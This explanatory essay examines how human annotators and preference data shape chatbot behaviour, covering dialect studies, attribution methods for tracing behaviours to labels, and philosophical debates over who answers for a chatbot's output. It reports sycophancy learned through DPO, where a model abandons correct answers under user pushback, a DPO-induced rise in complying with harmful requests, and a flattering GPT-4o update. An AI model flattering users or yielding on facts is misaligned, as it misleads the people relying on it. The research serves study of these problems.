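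Chooi suggests a better test, using existing collections of Kenyan and Philippine English. Remotasks closed in Kenya as well as Nigeria, but not in the Philippines. If the annotators' dialect matters, Llama 3.1 should have lost its relative closeness to Kenyan English but not to Philippine English. A general change in Meta's training methods would be much less likely to produce that pattern.

### Writers taken for machines

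A resemblance between African English and chatbot English could also arise without any annotators. The Kenyan writer Marcus Olang describes a client who asked him to rewrite a proposal with "a more human touch" because it sounded like ChatGPT. Olang replies that ChatGPT writes like him. Kenyan schools taught his generation to open an essay with a proverb, use impressive words and link every paragraph to the next, in a formal style inherited from British rule. Language models learned from books, academic papers and legal documents written in much the same style, which would explain the resemblance.

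Olang's explanation accounts for the similar tone better than for the difference between base and chat models, since both versions of Llama learned from the same books. But the two accounts can be combined: the model could learn the formal style in pretraining, and post-training could make it use that style more often, either because annotators liked it or because the company asked for it.

Accusations of using AI can have serious consequences for African writers. In 2026, The Atlantic reported that the detection program Pangram had classified the story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing as entirely AI-generated. Its Zimbabwean author, Simbarashe Kundizeza, denied using AI, according to MyJoyOnline's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story*. The Nigerian publisher Modupe Daramola responded that such allegations were "targeting Black and African writers".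 La Nación's *Por sospechas de uso de IA, se cae un contrato millonario* reports that the Nigerian novelist Jerry Falade lost a two-million-dollar book deal over similar suspicions. He also denies using AI and blames racial prejudice in publishing.

Chooi raises the possibility that detectors wrongly flag people whose English resembles that of annotators. Cremieux, in *Does African Writing Sound Like AI?*, offers some evidence that one detector, Pangram, does not. It flagged none of the articles recovered from the Pan African Review from before language models, and a growing share of later ones. This was an informal check of one publication by a blogger who praises the product. It suggests that formal African prose does not automatically set off Pangram, but it doesn't show whether any one accusation is fair. Detector results also can't show how a chatbot acquired its style.

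### Survey answers and annotators' opinions

Researchers compare models' opinions with people's similarly, using surveys instead of collections of text. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to each answer with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Base models tended to be closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people.

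Santurkar and colleagues noted a resemblance to the annotators described in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and educated. The connection is weak because only about one in six of the annotators who answered OpenAI's demographic survey was American, and nobody had asked them the Pew questions. The models are also several generations old, so the study is now mainly useful for its method and for showing that a model's opinions can differ before and after post-training.

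Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who built the Community Alignment dataset, made a larger comparison in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*. They compared 21 models with representative samples of people in five countries, 15,000 people in all. People's preferences varied much more than the models' responses did. This does not rule out that annotators pass their own opinions to models, because companies may hire similar annotators through the same vendors. The companies also train on much of the same web text, and they may give annotators similar instructions or train on one another's outputs. Any of these could help explain the narrow range of responses.

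Bhatia and colleagues' study of contested questions and Google DeepMind's study of Gemini compare stages of training, so they come closer to showing when a model's opinions change, but neither measured annotators' beliefs.

None of these studies shows that a model's opinions come from its annotators rather than from the guidelines or the pretraining text. The effects of guidelines are especially hard to separate from those of annotators' opinions. Suppose a company tells its annotators to prefer answers that set out both sides of the abortion debate. An annotator who opposes abortion and one who supports abortion rights should then choose the same answer, and the trained model will be neutral even though neither annotator is. Someone who saw only the model's answers might wrongly conclude that its annotators were moderates.

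To link a model's opinions to its annotators, researchers would need the annotators' own answers to the survey questions, the guidelines and the starting model. They could then check whether the model moved towards the annotators' opinions on questions that the guidelines left open. Ali and colleagues' experiment met some of these requirements, but it measured toxicity and emotional awareness instead of positions on public questions.

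### Which part of post-training?

A difference in behaviour between a base model and its chat version is associated with post-training as a whole. This association is well supported for Llama's vocabulary, because hundreds of words changed in frequency, including most of those known as AI vocabulary. The comparison measures only the combined effect of all the post-training stages, which could come from one large change or from several that partly cancel.

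Recent web pages probably contain a lot of chatbot text, so a base model trained on them may already use some of the words typical of chatbots before its own post-training begins. Comparing the base model with the released model would then understate how much of the released model's vocabulary comes from post-training, whether its own or that of other models.

Releases of intermediate versions would help researchers find the training stage at which a word becomes more common. Juzek and Ward mention the Allen Institute's OLMo models as a strong option for future work. Researchers could count how often Olmo 3 uses "nuanced" after each stage: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Since the published outline of that training includes no new comparisons by annotators, a large increase would have to come from something else, such as demonstrations or judgements produced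 by other models.

If the increase appeared in a model that did learn from annotators' comparisons, researchers would still not know whether the annotators liked the word or were following a rule that favoured formal answers, because both would produce the same choices in the data. To tell which, they would need the guidelines and a record of which annotator made each choice.

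## Tracing a behaviour back to particular labels

Suppose a developer has the starting model, every recorded comparison and the name of the annotator who made each one, all of which outsiders lack. The developer can then ask what the model would do if a single label (one recorded choice between two answers) had been absent or reversed. Researchers call methods for answering this question training data attribution.

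The most direct method is to remove the label, train the model again and compare the two models. Doing this for every label takes far too much computing time. The Allen Institute's OLMo 2, for example, was trained on 378,341 preference pairs. Even if each retraining took only an hour, testing the pairs one at a time would take 43 years.

Chance variation between training runs is another obstacle. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, retrained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 after removing pairs at random. The original model showed one unwanted behaviour in 7.63% of its answers to a set of test prompts. The rate was 6.78% after they removed 3,000 pairs, 8.18% after 12,000 and 6.67% after 30,000. The effect of a single label would be impossible to detect among changes of that size.

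### The influence function

An influence function estimates a label's effect from one trained model, without retraining. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, credit the idea to Frank Hampel's work in statistics in 1974 and apply it to reward models. Instead of deleting a label, they consider giving it slightly more weight than the others and work out how fast the trained model would change:

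$$\mathcal{I}_f(i) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the trained parameters, and $\ell_i$ is the reward model's loss on label $i$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell_i$ gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The minus sign is there because training moves parameters in the opposite direction.

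$H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the labels curves around $\theta^*$. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the change in directions where the other labels tightly constrain the parameters and enlarges it where they constrain them weakly. $f$ is whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as the score of one answer or the error on a set of test comparisons. Its gradient converts a change in the parameters into a change in $f$.

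Deleting one of $n$ labels removes a weight of $1/n$, so it changes $f$ by about $-\mathcal{I}_f(i)/n$. Reversing a label means deleting it and adding its opposite.

A reward model with a single parameter is enough to show the calculation. Let $\theta$ be the reward of an Amsterdam list organised by neighbourhood minus the reward of a bare list, and suppose that 60 of 100 annotators chose the neighbourhood list. The best fit is $\theta^* = \log(60/40) = 0.405$, which gives that list a 60% chance of winning. The gradient of the loss is −0.4 for a label in favour of the neighbourhood list and 0.6 for a label against it, and $H$ is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. If $f$ is simply $\theta$, a label in favour has an influence of $0.4/0.24 = 1.67$ and a label against has an influence of $-0.6/0.24 = -2.5$. Reversing one of the 60 favourable labels should therefore change $\theta$ by

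$$\frac{-2.5 - 1.67}{100} = -0.042$$

Refitting the model to a split of 59 to 41 gives −0.041, so the estimate is very accurate. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the starting model gives the two kinds of answer equally often, this reversal would lower the neighbourhood list's share of the trained model's answers from 98.3% to 97.4%.

A label against the majority has one and a half times the influence of a label with the majority, because the model gave it a lower probability. But all 60 favourable labels have the same influence, so the calculation gives no reason to single out any of the 60 annotators as the source of the model's behaviour. A single label matters much more when there are few labels. If only ten people had compared the lists and split 6 to 4, reversing one favourable label would cut the neighbourhood list's share from 98% to 50%.

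The formula is less reliable for real networks. It assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it, and neither is generally true of a language model. The Hessian is also enormous. Min and colleagues adjusted 42 million parameters, so their Hessian would have had 42 million rows and columns. They used an approximation called DataInf, which needs only products of gradients, and compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence scores another 92 seconds. They could not compare these scores with exact ones, which would take too much computation for a model of this size, so they tested whether the scores were useful.

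### Finding labels that researchers had reversed

For this test, Min and colleagues planted errors in two sets of 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In one set, they took a random fifth of the comparisons and made the longer answer win, which reversed 6.56% of the set's labels. In the other, they reversed 4.17% of the labels so that the more sycophantic answer won. They then trained a reward model on each set and measured how much each label influenced the model's error on separate test comparisons, in which the winning answers were short or free of sycophancy. They treated the labels that raised this error the most as suspect.

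For a randomly chosen pair of one reversed and one untouched label, the reversed label would have the higher influence score 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% for guessing. Four other scoring methods, which used signals such as the reward model's confidence, reached at most 62% for length and 59% for sycophancy. The influence scores also identified more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o did at the same rate of false alarms.

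Most flags would still be false alarms, because reversed labels are rare. To catch 80% of the labels reversed for length, a developer would also have to flag about 34% of the untouched ones. About 790 of the 5,500 flags would be correct, or one in seven. For sycophancy, about one flag in 16 would be correct.

Some of the false alarms may be real mistakes by Anthropic's annotators, so Min and colleagues also scored the unaltered data. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the answers again without seeing the original labels. Of the 100 labels that the length test flagged most strongly, they considered 47 wrong and 38 right, and called 15 ties, compared with 13 wrong in a random sample of 100. The scores therefore help find doubtful labels, although the judges agreed with many of the labels flagged.

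"Wrong" here means that later readers preferred the other answer. In the same check for sycophancy, the judges rejected 55 of the 100 flagged labels but also 33 of 100 random ones. It is unlikely that a third of the original annotators' choices were careless, so some of these cases are probably ordinary disagreement.

The scores also depend on the standard a researcher sets by choosing the test comparisons. When Min and colleagues replaced the short winning answers with long ones, the 80% figure fell to 20%, far worse than guessing, because the scores now favoured the labels they were meant to detect. Influence scores depend on the model too. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticises methods of selecting preference data that treat quality as a property of the data alone and overlook the model, the training settings and the objective.

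The reward model trained on the data with planted length errors was right on 49.9% of test comparisons in which the shorter answer won. Reversing as many flagged labels as the team had planted, then retraining, raised this to 59.4%, about the same as training on the original labels (58.5%). Reversing 50% more labels raised it to 64.1%, but accuracy on comparisons in which the longer answer won fell to 38.1%, compared with 41.8% for the original labels. By then the team was overruling Anthropic's annotators in favour of short answers as well as correcting the errors it had planted.

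### An unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2

Min and colleagues traced labels only as far as a reward model. Xiao and Aranguri studied a chat model's answers, using a method based on activations, the numbers that each layer of a network produces as it processes a text. Activations represent the information the model has extracted from the text so far.

The method starts with a prompt that the model answers differently before and after DPO. Xiao and Aranguri fed both answers to the earlier model, averaged the activations over each answer at one layer, and subtracted the old answer's average from the new one's. The result is a vector $v_b$ that represents the change in behaviour. They did the same for each preference pair, subtracting the losing answer's average from the winning one's to get a vector $v_d$, which represents the direction in which that pair pushes the model. They then ranked the pairs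 by cosine similarity:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_b \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_b \rVert\, \lVert v_d \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Its advantage over gradient methods is its lower cost. Ranking all 378,341 pairs took about $30 of computing, compared with $320 for a gradient method called LESS.

Xiao and Aranguri took a sample of prompts and pairs and grouped those with similar scores, without choosing a behaviour in advance. One group showed that DPO had taught the model to put titles in bold, and another that it had taught the model to give longer replies to short greetings. A third, more worrying group showed that the model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests in some formats, which it had almost never done before DPO.

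To test the ranking, they removed the top pairs or reversed their labels, then repeated DPO from the same starting point. A language model judged 100 answers to each of 120 prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, which was 7.63% for the original model.

| How the pairs were ranked | 3,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
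| Similarity of gradients (LESS) | 3.75% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| A language model's toxicity ratings | 3.48% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Similarity of activations | 5.13% | 2.86% | 1.66% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs with the most similar activations cut the behaviour by about 63%, and reversing them cut it by 78%. The removal result is easier to interpret because it is well outside the range of the random removals and the model's score on a mathematics test did not fall. Reversing 30,000 random pairs also reduced the behaviour, by 35%, and reversal lowered the mathematics score from 72.5% to 68 or 69% whichever ranking the team used. Some of the 78% reduction may therefore come from undoing part of the general effect of DPO training.

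Toxicity ratings worked better than activations when the team removed only 3,000 pairs, and nearly as well when it removed 30,000. This makes sense because the cause was visible in the text. Many of the top-ranked pairs contained a harmful request, a winning answer that complied and a losing answer that refused.

No annotator had preferred those answers. For each prompt, the Allen Institute collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them against a rubric. It labelled the answer with the highest grade as preferred and picked the rejected answer at random from the rest. Someone wrote the rubric, and OpenAI's annotators helped to train GPT-4o, but the OLMo 2 data doesn't connect any grade to them, so a preference can be traced only as far as GPT-4o and the rubric.

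The behaviour can be traced to the models that wrote the answers, because the dataset records which model wrote each one. A few models supplied far more than their share of the top-ranked pairs. When Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair from the four most over-represented models, the rate of harmful answers fell to 2.33%. It fell to 1.17%, their largest reduction, when they chose the four models using a variant of their ranking.

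### When the cause is spread over the whole dataset

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried the same approach on sycophancy. They measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model gave up a correct answer to a factual question when the user objected. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%. They ranked the roughly 260,000 preference pairs by activations and removed up to 60,000 of the most suspicious, but sycophancy barely changed.

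The labels had nevertheless caused it. About half of the pairs came from delta learning, in which a large model's answer is always labelled better than a small model's. The large one, Qwen3-32B, gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one, Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained only on these pairs, the rate was 35%. It fell to 0.6% when they reversed every label but kept the same prompts and answers.

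The individual pairs look harmless. In the whole dataset, the researchers found only 11 conversations in which a user corrects a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gives in. Winning answers didn't agree with users more often than losing ones did. A random selection of 75,000 delta learning pairs produced the full effect, so a developer could discard more than 70% of the dataset without making the model less sycophantic.

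Blank and colleagues may have weakened the ranking by taking the new answers' activations from the model after DPO. Xiao and Aranguri had tried this and found it worse than using the earlier model for both answers. But the results with reversed labels and random subsets don't depend on the ranking, and they are good evidence that the cause was spread across many labels.

In a case like this, asking what would happen without a particular label is misleading, because removing one pair, or even tens of thousands, changes almost nothing, even though the labels together determine the behaviour. Models wrote these answers, and no person chose between them, but a slight preference shared by many annotators would probably be just as hard to trace. If annotators do prefer texts with many overused words 52.4% of the time, that preference would show up in the balance of thousands of choices, few of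 which would look unusual.

### A control that ignores the behaviour

In RLHF, researchers also have to trace how the reward model's scores changed the assistant. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) examines a similar problem, whether attribution methods can find the answers that taught a model a behaviour during reinforcement learning. The paper is by a single independent researcher, and its experiments used one model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained three times.

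Nautiyal planted a behaviour so that its cause would be known. He first used a few examples to train the model to respond to a made-up word with a made-up code. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, a program gave extra reward to some of the answers that contained the code. In earlier runs with a very similar set-up, removing the answers with extra reward and retraining made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

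About 40% of the answers that the attribution methods ranked highest had received the extra reward, compared with 9% expected by chance. But Nautiyal's evaluation software, BehaviorTrace, includes a control that ranks training steps by the size of their gradients and uses no information about the behaviour. The control scored 42%, 40% and 39% in the three runs, and it beat every attribution method in two of them.

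This happened because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from them when they all have the same reward. The extra reward created differences between the answers, so the steps that included it had larger gradients. The methods had mostly detected when the model was learning and could not identify which answers taught it the code. Among the steps in which the model learned, every method was within about 3 percentage points of chance, although the design made it hard to do better because all the answers in a step shared one gradient.

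Scoring each answer separately gave unstable results. On one trained model, a method ranked answers with the code above answers without it 62% of the time, but 53% of the time on new answers from the same model. Nautiyal had more success with single tokens. The gradient for the code itself pointed in the expected direction in all three runs, so tracing a phrase may be easier than tracing a whole answer.

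The study used one small model, an artificial behaviour and no human labels, so it can't show how well attribution would work on a commercial assistant. It does give good reason to distrust a ranking that nobody has compared with a control. Xiao and Aranguri's result holds up better by this standard, because they compared their ranking with random removal and confirmed it by retraining. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so a pair cannot rank highly just because its vector is large.

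### From a label to a person

An influence score applies to a label, so linking it to a person requires a record of who made that label. Records of comparisons usually do not include the annotator, though Community Alignment is an exception and numbers its annotators. Companies presumably keep such records to pay people and check their work, but outsiders rarely see them.

Identifiers would let a developer test whether one annotator's labels caused a behaviour by removing them all at once and retraining, as Xiao and Aranguri did with all the pairs from certain models. This would take far less computation than retraining for every label. InstructGPT would need 40 retrainings, and about 20 would cover the people who supplied 80% of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. The developer would also need to remove equal numbers of random labels for comparison and to repeat the runs. None of these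 studies removed labels by annotator.

Annotators may be identifiable even without an identifying number. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied two tasks in which the same four people labelled pairs of sentences and explained each choice in writing. In one task, they decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The explanations mostly reflected the sentences, so the researchers converted each label and explanation into an embedding and subtracted the part that came from the sentences. A classifier picked the right annotator 56.5% of the time from one such embedding, compared with 25% by guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 embeddings by the same person.

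The four annotators had consistent habits. One wrote the longest explanations, and another most often used the first person and words such as "might". They also differed in their labels, but the explanations make this result relevant to programmes such as Project Lily, whose annotators write critiques. Deleting names from a file of critiques may not make it anonymous to someone who has other writing by the same people. However, identifying one person among thousands would be much harder than among four, and an annotator who only clicks on the better answer leaves far less to recognise.

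Chen and colleagues also trained small models to imitate each annotator. They trained each model on that person's labels and explanations, then used DPO with the person's response as the preferred one and another annotator's as the rejected one. Another language model read single outputs and tried to tell which of the four annotators each resembled. For the best Qwen model, it chose the intended person 33% of the time on the first task and 56% on the second, a paraphrase task. So a model trained separately on one annotator can pick up that person's manner, but a commercial assistant learns from many annotators at once, and their habits mix.

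Chen and colleagues recommend keeping annotators anonymous and modelling individuals only with appropriate consent. They also warn against using such models to infer private attributes, since an annotator's repeated choices can reflect their culture or politics. The lasting identifiers that make it possible to study an annotator's influence also make it easier to profile that person, who may have agreed only to rate answers for an hourly wage.

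Employers could also use influence scores to judge their annotators. Min and colleagues describe a benign version, in which a novice learns an expert's priorities from the scores. In their simulation, agreement between the two rose by 15.8%, but both annotators were formulas that weighted four ratings of each answer. A company with real annotators might treat a high score as proof of bad work. The judges in the same paper upheld 38 of the 100 labels with the worst scores for length, so penalising annotators for such scores would often punish reasonable choices.

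Finally, suppose a user wants to know who is responsible for the sentence in the Amsterdam list that advises booking the Rijksmuseum in advance. With complete records, a developer could rank the training examples, remove the top few thousand and retrain. If the new model recommended booking much less often, and removing random examples had no such effect, the developer would have good evidence that the top-ranked examples together caused the behaviour. Those examples would probably include work by many annotators, and removing any one person's share would usually make as little difference as changing one vote in 60.

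A model's behaviour might be traceable to one annotator if that person supplied nearly all the examples on a subject. But retraining the model without their labels would only show how the labels affect how often it gives a certain kind of advice. It could not trace a particular sentence to that annotator, because the model chooses its words partly at random.

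## Who is the author of an output, and who answers for it

A developer might prove, by retraining a model, that annotators' choices led it to recommend booking the Rijksmuseum in advance. That would establish what caused the advice, but not whether anyone told the user to book, or who owes the user an apology if the museum is closed that day. Philosophers of language treat this as a question about assertion, which means presenting something as true and becoming answerable for it. They disagree over whether a chatbot's sentence is nobody's assertion, the company's, the chatbot's own, or a composite of many people's voices.

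### Sentences that nobody asserts

A true sentence can appear without anyone asserting it. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) imagine ants that happen to spell out in the sand that N'djamena is the capital of Chad. The ants assert nothing because they do not intend to say anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if there are certain intentions behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that asserting, promising or asking requires an understanding of other minds, that this understanding requires a causal theory of them, and that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. The claim about causal relations is empirical, and the models keep changing.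 Williams and Bayne also note that even ordinary adult conversation may not involve as much reasoning about other minds as such accounts of assertion require.

Annotators have a larger part in the argument of *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025), which sets two requirements for assertion. A speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, which roughly means that they are supposed to be true or informative, and other agents must be able to sanction the speaker for getting things wrong. A base model's text is supposed only to be probable, so it has no descriptive function. Fine-tuning for correctness may supply one, and if so, annotators who reward true answers help to create it.

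Butlin and Viebahn deny that current chatbots assert anything, because nobody can sanction them. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, a speaker can be sanctioned only if people keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. RLHF may make a model sensitive in this way, since people's judgements change what it tends to output. But a thermometer with a feedback button might be sensitive in the same way if it cleaned and recalibrated itself after enough complaints. Nothing is bad for a thermometer, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that today's chatbots have interests either.

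On this account, annotators improve an instrument, and how much depends on what the company asks them to judge. Project Lily's scores mostly leave accuracy out, so they probably do little to make ChatGPT's sentences more accurate. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot Apologies*, describe a common worry about outputs that look like assertions but have no connection to the truth. Critics often call such output bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines as talk produced without concern for its truth. The label fits better when a model is rewarded only for pleasing its raters than when it is trained on answers that a program has checked.

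Williams and Bayne discuss Mallory's view that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who makes assertions. Annotators would then be something like the character's scriptwriters. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in how well it serves as a prop.

Someone may have to answer for an output even if nobody asserted it. A company that sells a faulty thermometer owes its customers a refund, even though nobody asserted the temperatures the thermometer showed.

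### The company speaking by proxy

*Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) predates chatbots built on large language models, and its main example is a route planner. Google Maps can produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no person has ever considered, so no engineer composed them. By contrast, a thermometer's designer can predict every reading from the temperature alone. Nickel therefore gives the route planner part of the authorship. It supplies the content of the message, while a person or company may supply the force that makes the words count as a statement or a promise.

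Nickel gives the example of a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour. Lisa chooses the brand and decides how to ask for it, but Bart has to answer for the purchase. A company that deploys a talking system can be answerable for the system's output in the same way. Nickel calls it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise, and he warns that nobody may be accountable unless law or convention assigns the responsibility to someone.

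On this account, even a machine can be insincere. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays the engineers of a navigation system to misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. A chatbot developer could do something similar by instructing annotators to prefer answers that recommend certain hotels. Each annotator would honestly report which answer fitted the guidelines, but the trained model's advice would still mislead users, as the developer intended.

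Nickel also imagines an airline whose automatic ticket seller misses a price rise. The airline claims that the sales do not bind it because they did not reflect its intentions. A tribunal in British Columbia heard a related argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada's chatbot had told a grieving passenger to apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

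The airline is an easy case because it wanted the chatbot to speak for it about fares. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no clear principal, the person or organisation a proxy speaks for. They contrast such chatbots with an example from Green and Michel, in which a police department uses AI to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses every fine the AI issues. OpenAI has not endorsed in advance everything ChatGPT writes about Amsterdam.

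Butlin and Viebahn object to treating a chatbot as a proxy that speaks for a principal. A proxy who reads out a script makes no assertion, but a chatbot composes new text and seems to be more than a reader. A proxy who is free to interpret the principal's wishes does make assertions, about what the principal thinks. Treating the chatbot as that kind of proxy therefore raises again every doubt about whether it can assert anything.

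The objection about endorsement is weaker when ChatGPT avoids claiming human experiences, because it is following a rule that OpenAI wrote and had annotators apply. It makes sense to treat the company as endorsing that output. The objection is stronger when ChatGPT gives a museum's opening hours, because it can do so without anyone at OpenAI having taken a view on them.

An annotator fits the role of principal poorly in either case, because an annotator neither deploys the assistant nor has the power to correct it, whereas Bart can send Lisa back to the shop. An annotator is more like someone who once taught Lisa how to ask for things.

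### The chatbot's own assertion

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots themselves make assertions. Chatbots remain in use partly because their outputs are informative often enough. They also seem to switch between stating, recommending and storytelling, and people who object to a falsehood in a statement accept it in a story. Finally, advanced chatbots defend, explain and withdraw their claims much as people do.

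Williams and Bayne don't call the outputs full assertions, however. They compare them to a toddler's answer of "zoo!" when someone asks about the day. The toddler has only some of the abilities behind an adult's assertion, and has those only in part, so they call this proto-assertion. Some of their evidence comes from research on the internal activations of two Llama models, which found patterns that tracked whether a sentence was true. Shifting these patterns made the models treat false statements as true, which suggests the patterns are at least somewhat like beliefs.

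Calling a chatbot's output a proto-assertion describes the chatbot's abilities but doesn't settle who is responsible for a mistake. If a toddler says the zoo is open and a parent drives there to find it closed, the parent can't reasonably demand compensation from the toddler.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks the company often cannot answer for it either. He imagines Alexa 2.0, an assistant that adapts to its owner over about a year. If it orders chocolate but socks arrive, Amazon owes the owner an apology. But if the owner tells it to turn the oven on at six and dinner is still cold, Löhr considers a complaint to Amazon futile, because the device is not defective and no engineer controls what it learns. Statements and promises also create obligations to a particular listener, so the owner wants an answer from whoever made the promise. Löhr concludes that it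 is best to attribute responsibility to the chatbot, and that people may need to broaden their concept of responsibility to do so.

His example depends on a device that keeps learning from one owner. The assistants that annotators help to train acquire most of their behaviour before release, and the company decides when to retrain or withdraw them. A company may also know that a certain kind of mistake will happen without being able to foresee each instance. An airline cannot predict which suitcase it will lose, but it still owes the passenger for the loss. Even if the chatbot apologises, the company still has to provide any refund or repair.

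### A composite position

In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model speaks from a particular position. That position builds up in layers, from the texts people have written and the developer's selection of them, through annotators, safety teams and system prompts, to the live conversation. Companies, by contrast, tend to present their models as neutral, which would mean that they speak from nowhere, while Neuman suggests that a model can speak from everywhere because it contains representations of so many social identities. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that a model is not an accountable speaker, but they apply the idea of a position because people treat its text as if someone were speaking.

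Each layer inherits material from the one below and may change it in unplanned ways. The makers of C4, a large collection of web text, tried to filter out harmful content, but their filter removed African-American English and LGBTQ text. Annotators who later compared a model's answers could choose only among answers the model could still write. Later layers also affect the output. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which how the questions were framed explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political test.

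On this view, annotators contribute to the output but are not its speakers. The view also draws attention to which contributors companies describe. According to Murray-Rust and colleagues, published statements about a model's creators tend to concern people in weaker positions, such as annotators and users, while vendors can rely on abstract claims of virtue. For example, a report might list the ages and nationalities of ChatGPT's annotators but omit who wrote their guidelines.

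However, taking a position doesn't commit anyone to answering for an output. A user who learns that six layers contributed to a false sentence about a museum still doesn't know who should correct it. Murray-Rust and colleagues locate accountability in the whole arrangement of people and systems, and they want the people who build models to own the position they take. But a user can't send a complaint to an arrangement, so some person or company has to answer complaints on its behalf.

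### One choice between two answers

Suppose an annotator prefers answer A, the Amsterdam list organised by neighbourhood, to answer B, the bare list. A year later, the assistant tells a user that the Rijksmuseum is quietest before ten in the morning, although neither A nor B mentioned crowds.

The annotator's choice may have helped cause the sentence. A reward model could have learned from this choice and thousands of others that people like practical detail, and the claim about crowds could have come from a travel blog in the pretraining text. But the annotator never expressed the claim, does not know the assistant made it, and may believe it is false.

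Choosing A didn't even commit the annotator to the sentences in A, because the choice only ranked A above the other answer. An annotator can prefer one answer while thinking that both contain mistakes, just as a teacher can give the higher mark to the better of two failing essays.

Even if the annotator endorsed a general rule, such as "include practical detail", which the assistant then applied, the annotator would be at most a partial author of the assistant's tendency to include such detail. That is doubtful too, because the annotator may have chosen A only for its layout. So Karpathy's "you're asking a human data labeler" is wrong about who is speaking in this case, though it may be a fair warning about whose tastes influenced the answer.

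The annotator view is more plausible for demonstrations. If an annotator wrote "Book the Rijksmuseum in advance" and the model repeats it word for word, the annotator composed the sentence, much as a speechwriter composes a minister's speech. But the minister makes the statement. The annotator wrote for an imaginary user, in the voice of an assistant and under someone else's guidelines. In Nickel's terms, the annotator supplied the content but not the force.

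If annotators had the authority role described in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a representative group of them could decide what an assistant should be allowed to say. This would not make them authors of every output, just as voting for a law does not make people authors of every judgement that applies it.

### Knowledge, control and many hands

A person can be responsible for a harmful output without having asserted it. Löhr summarises two common conditions for moral responsibility, that the person had some control over the event and that they could have foreseen it. Negligence can also make someone responsible, for example if they failed to foresee what a careful person would have.

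A careful annotator usually has little control over the work and can foresee little of its effect. The guidelines define a good answer, the employer sets the time limit, and the annotator may not know which company will use the judgement or in what product. The annotator cannot test the finished model, withdraw a label after learning of a problem, or know which of millions of later conversations the label will affect.

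Contributing only a small share of the data excuses an annotator less than it might seem. In the earlier example of 100 choices between two lists, reversing one label changed nearly 1% of the model's answers. If a million users asked the question, more than 8,000 answers would change. A careful annotator is excused mainly because they could not have known that the label would matter so much.

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for them. He called this the "problem of many hands". The same problem can arise in annotation. Suppose that 40 annotators reward a bad habit, when ten would have been enough for the model to acquire it. Each annotator can truthfully say that the model would have the habit without them, although together they caused it.

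One reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. This applies to annotators only if they know, or should know, what the others are doing, and someone rating answers alone at home seldom does. Thompson's own reply was to hold individuals responsible. For a chatbot, that means looking for people who knew more and could do more, such as whoever wrote the guideline, set the time limit or approved the release. Others treat the company as an agent in its own right, which can be responsible for a result that no employee foresaw. The last two replies are compatible, since the company can answer to users while its managers answer for their own decisions.

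OpenAI and its users were in different positions when the company released a GPT-4o update that flattered people. OpenAI knew its testers had doubts and could withdraw the model, while a user who clicked thumbs up had not been told of those doubts and could not withdraw it.

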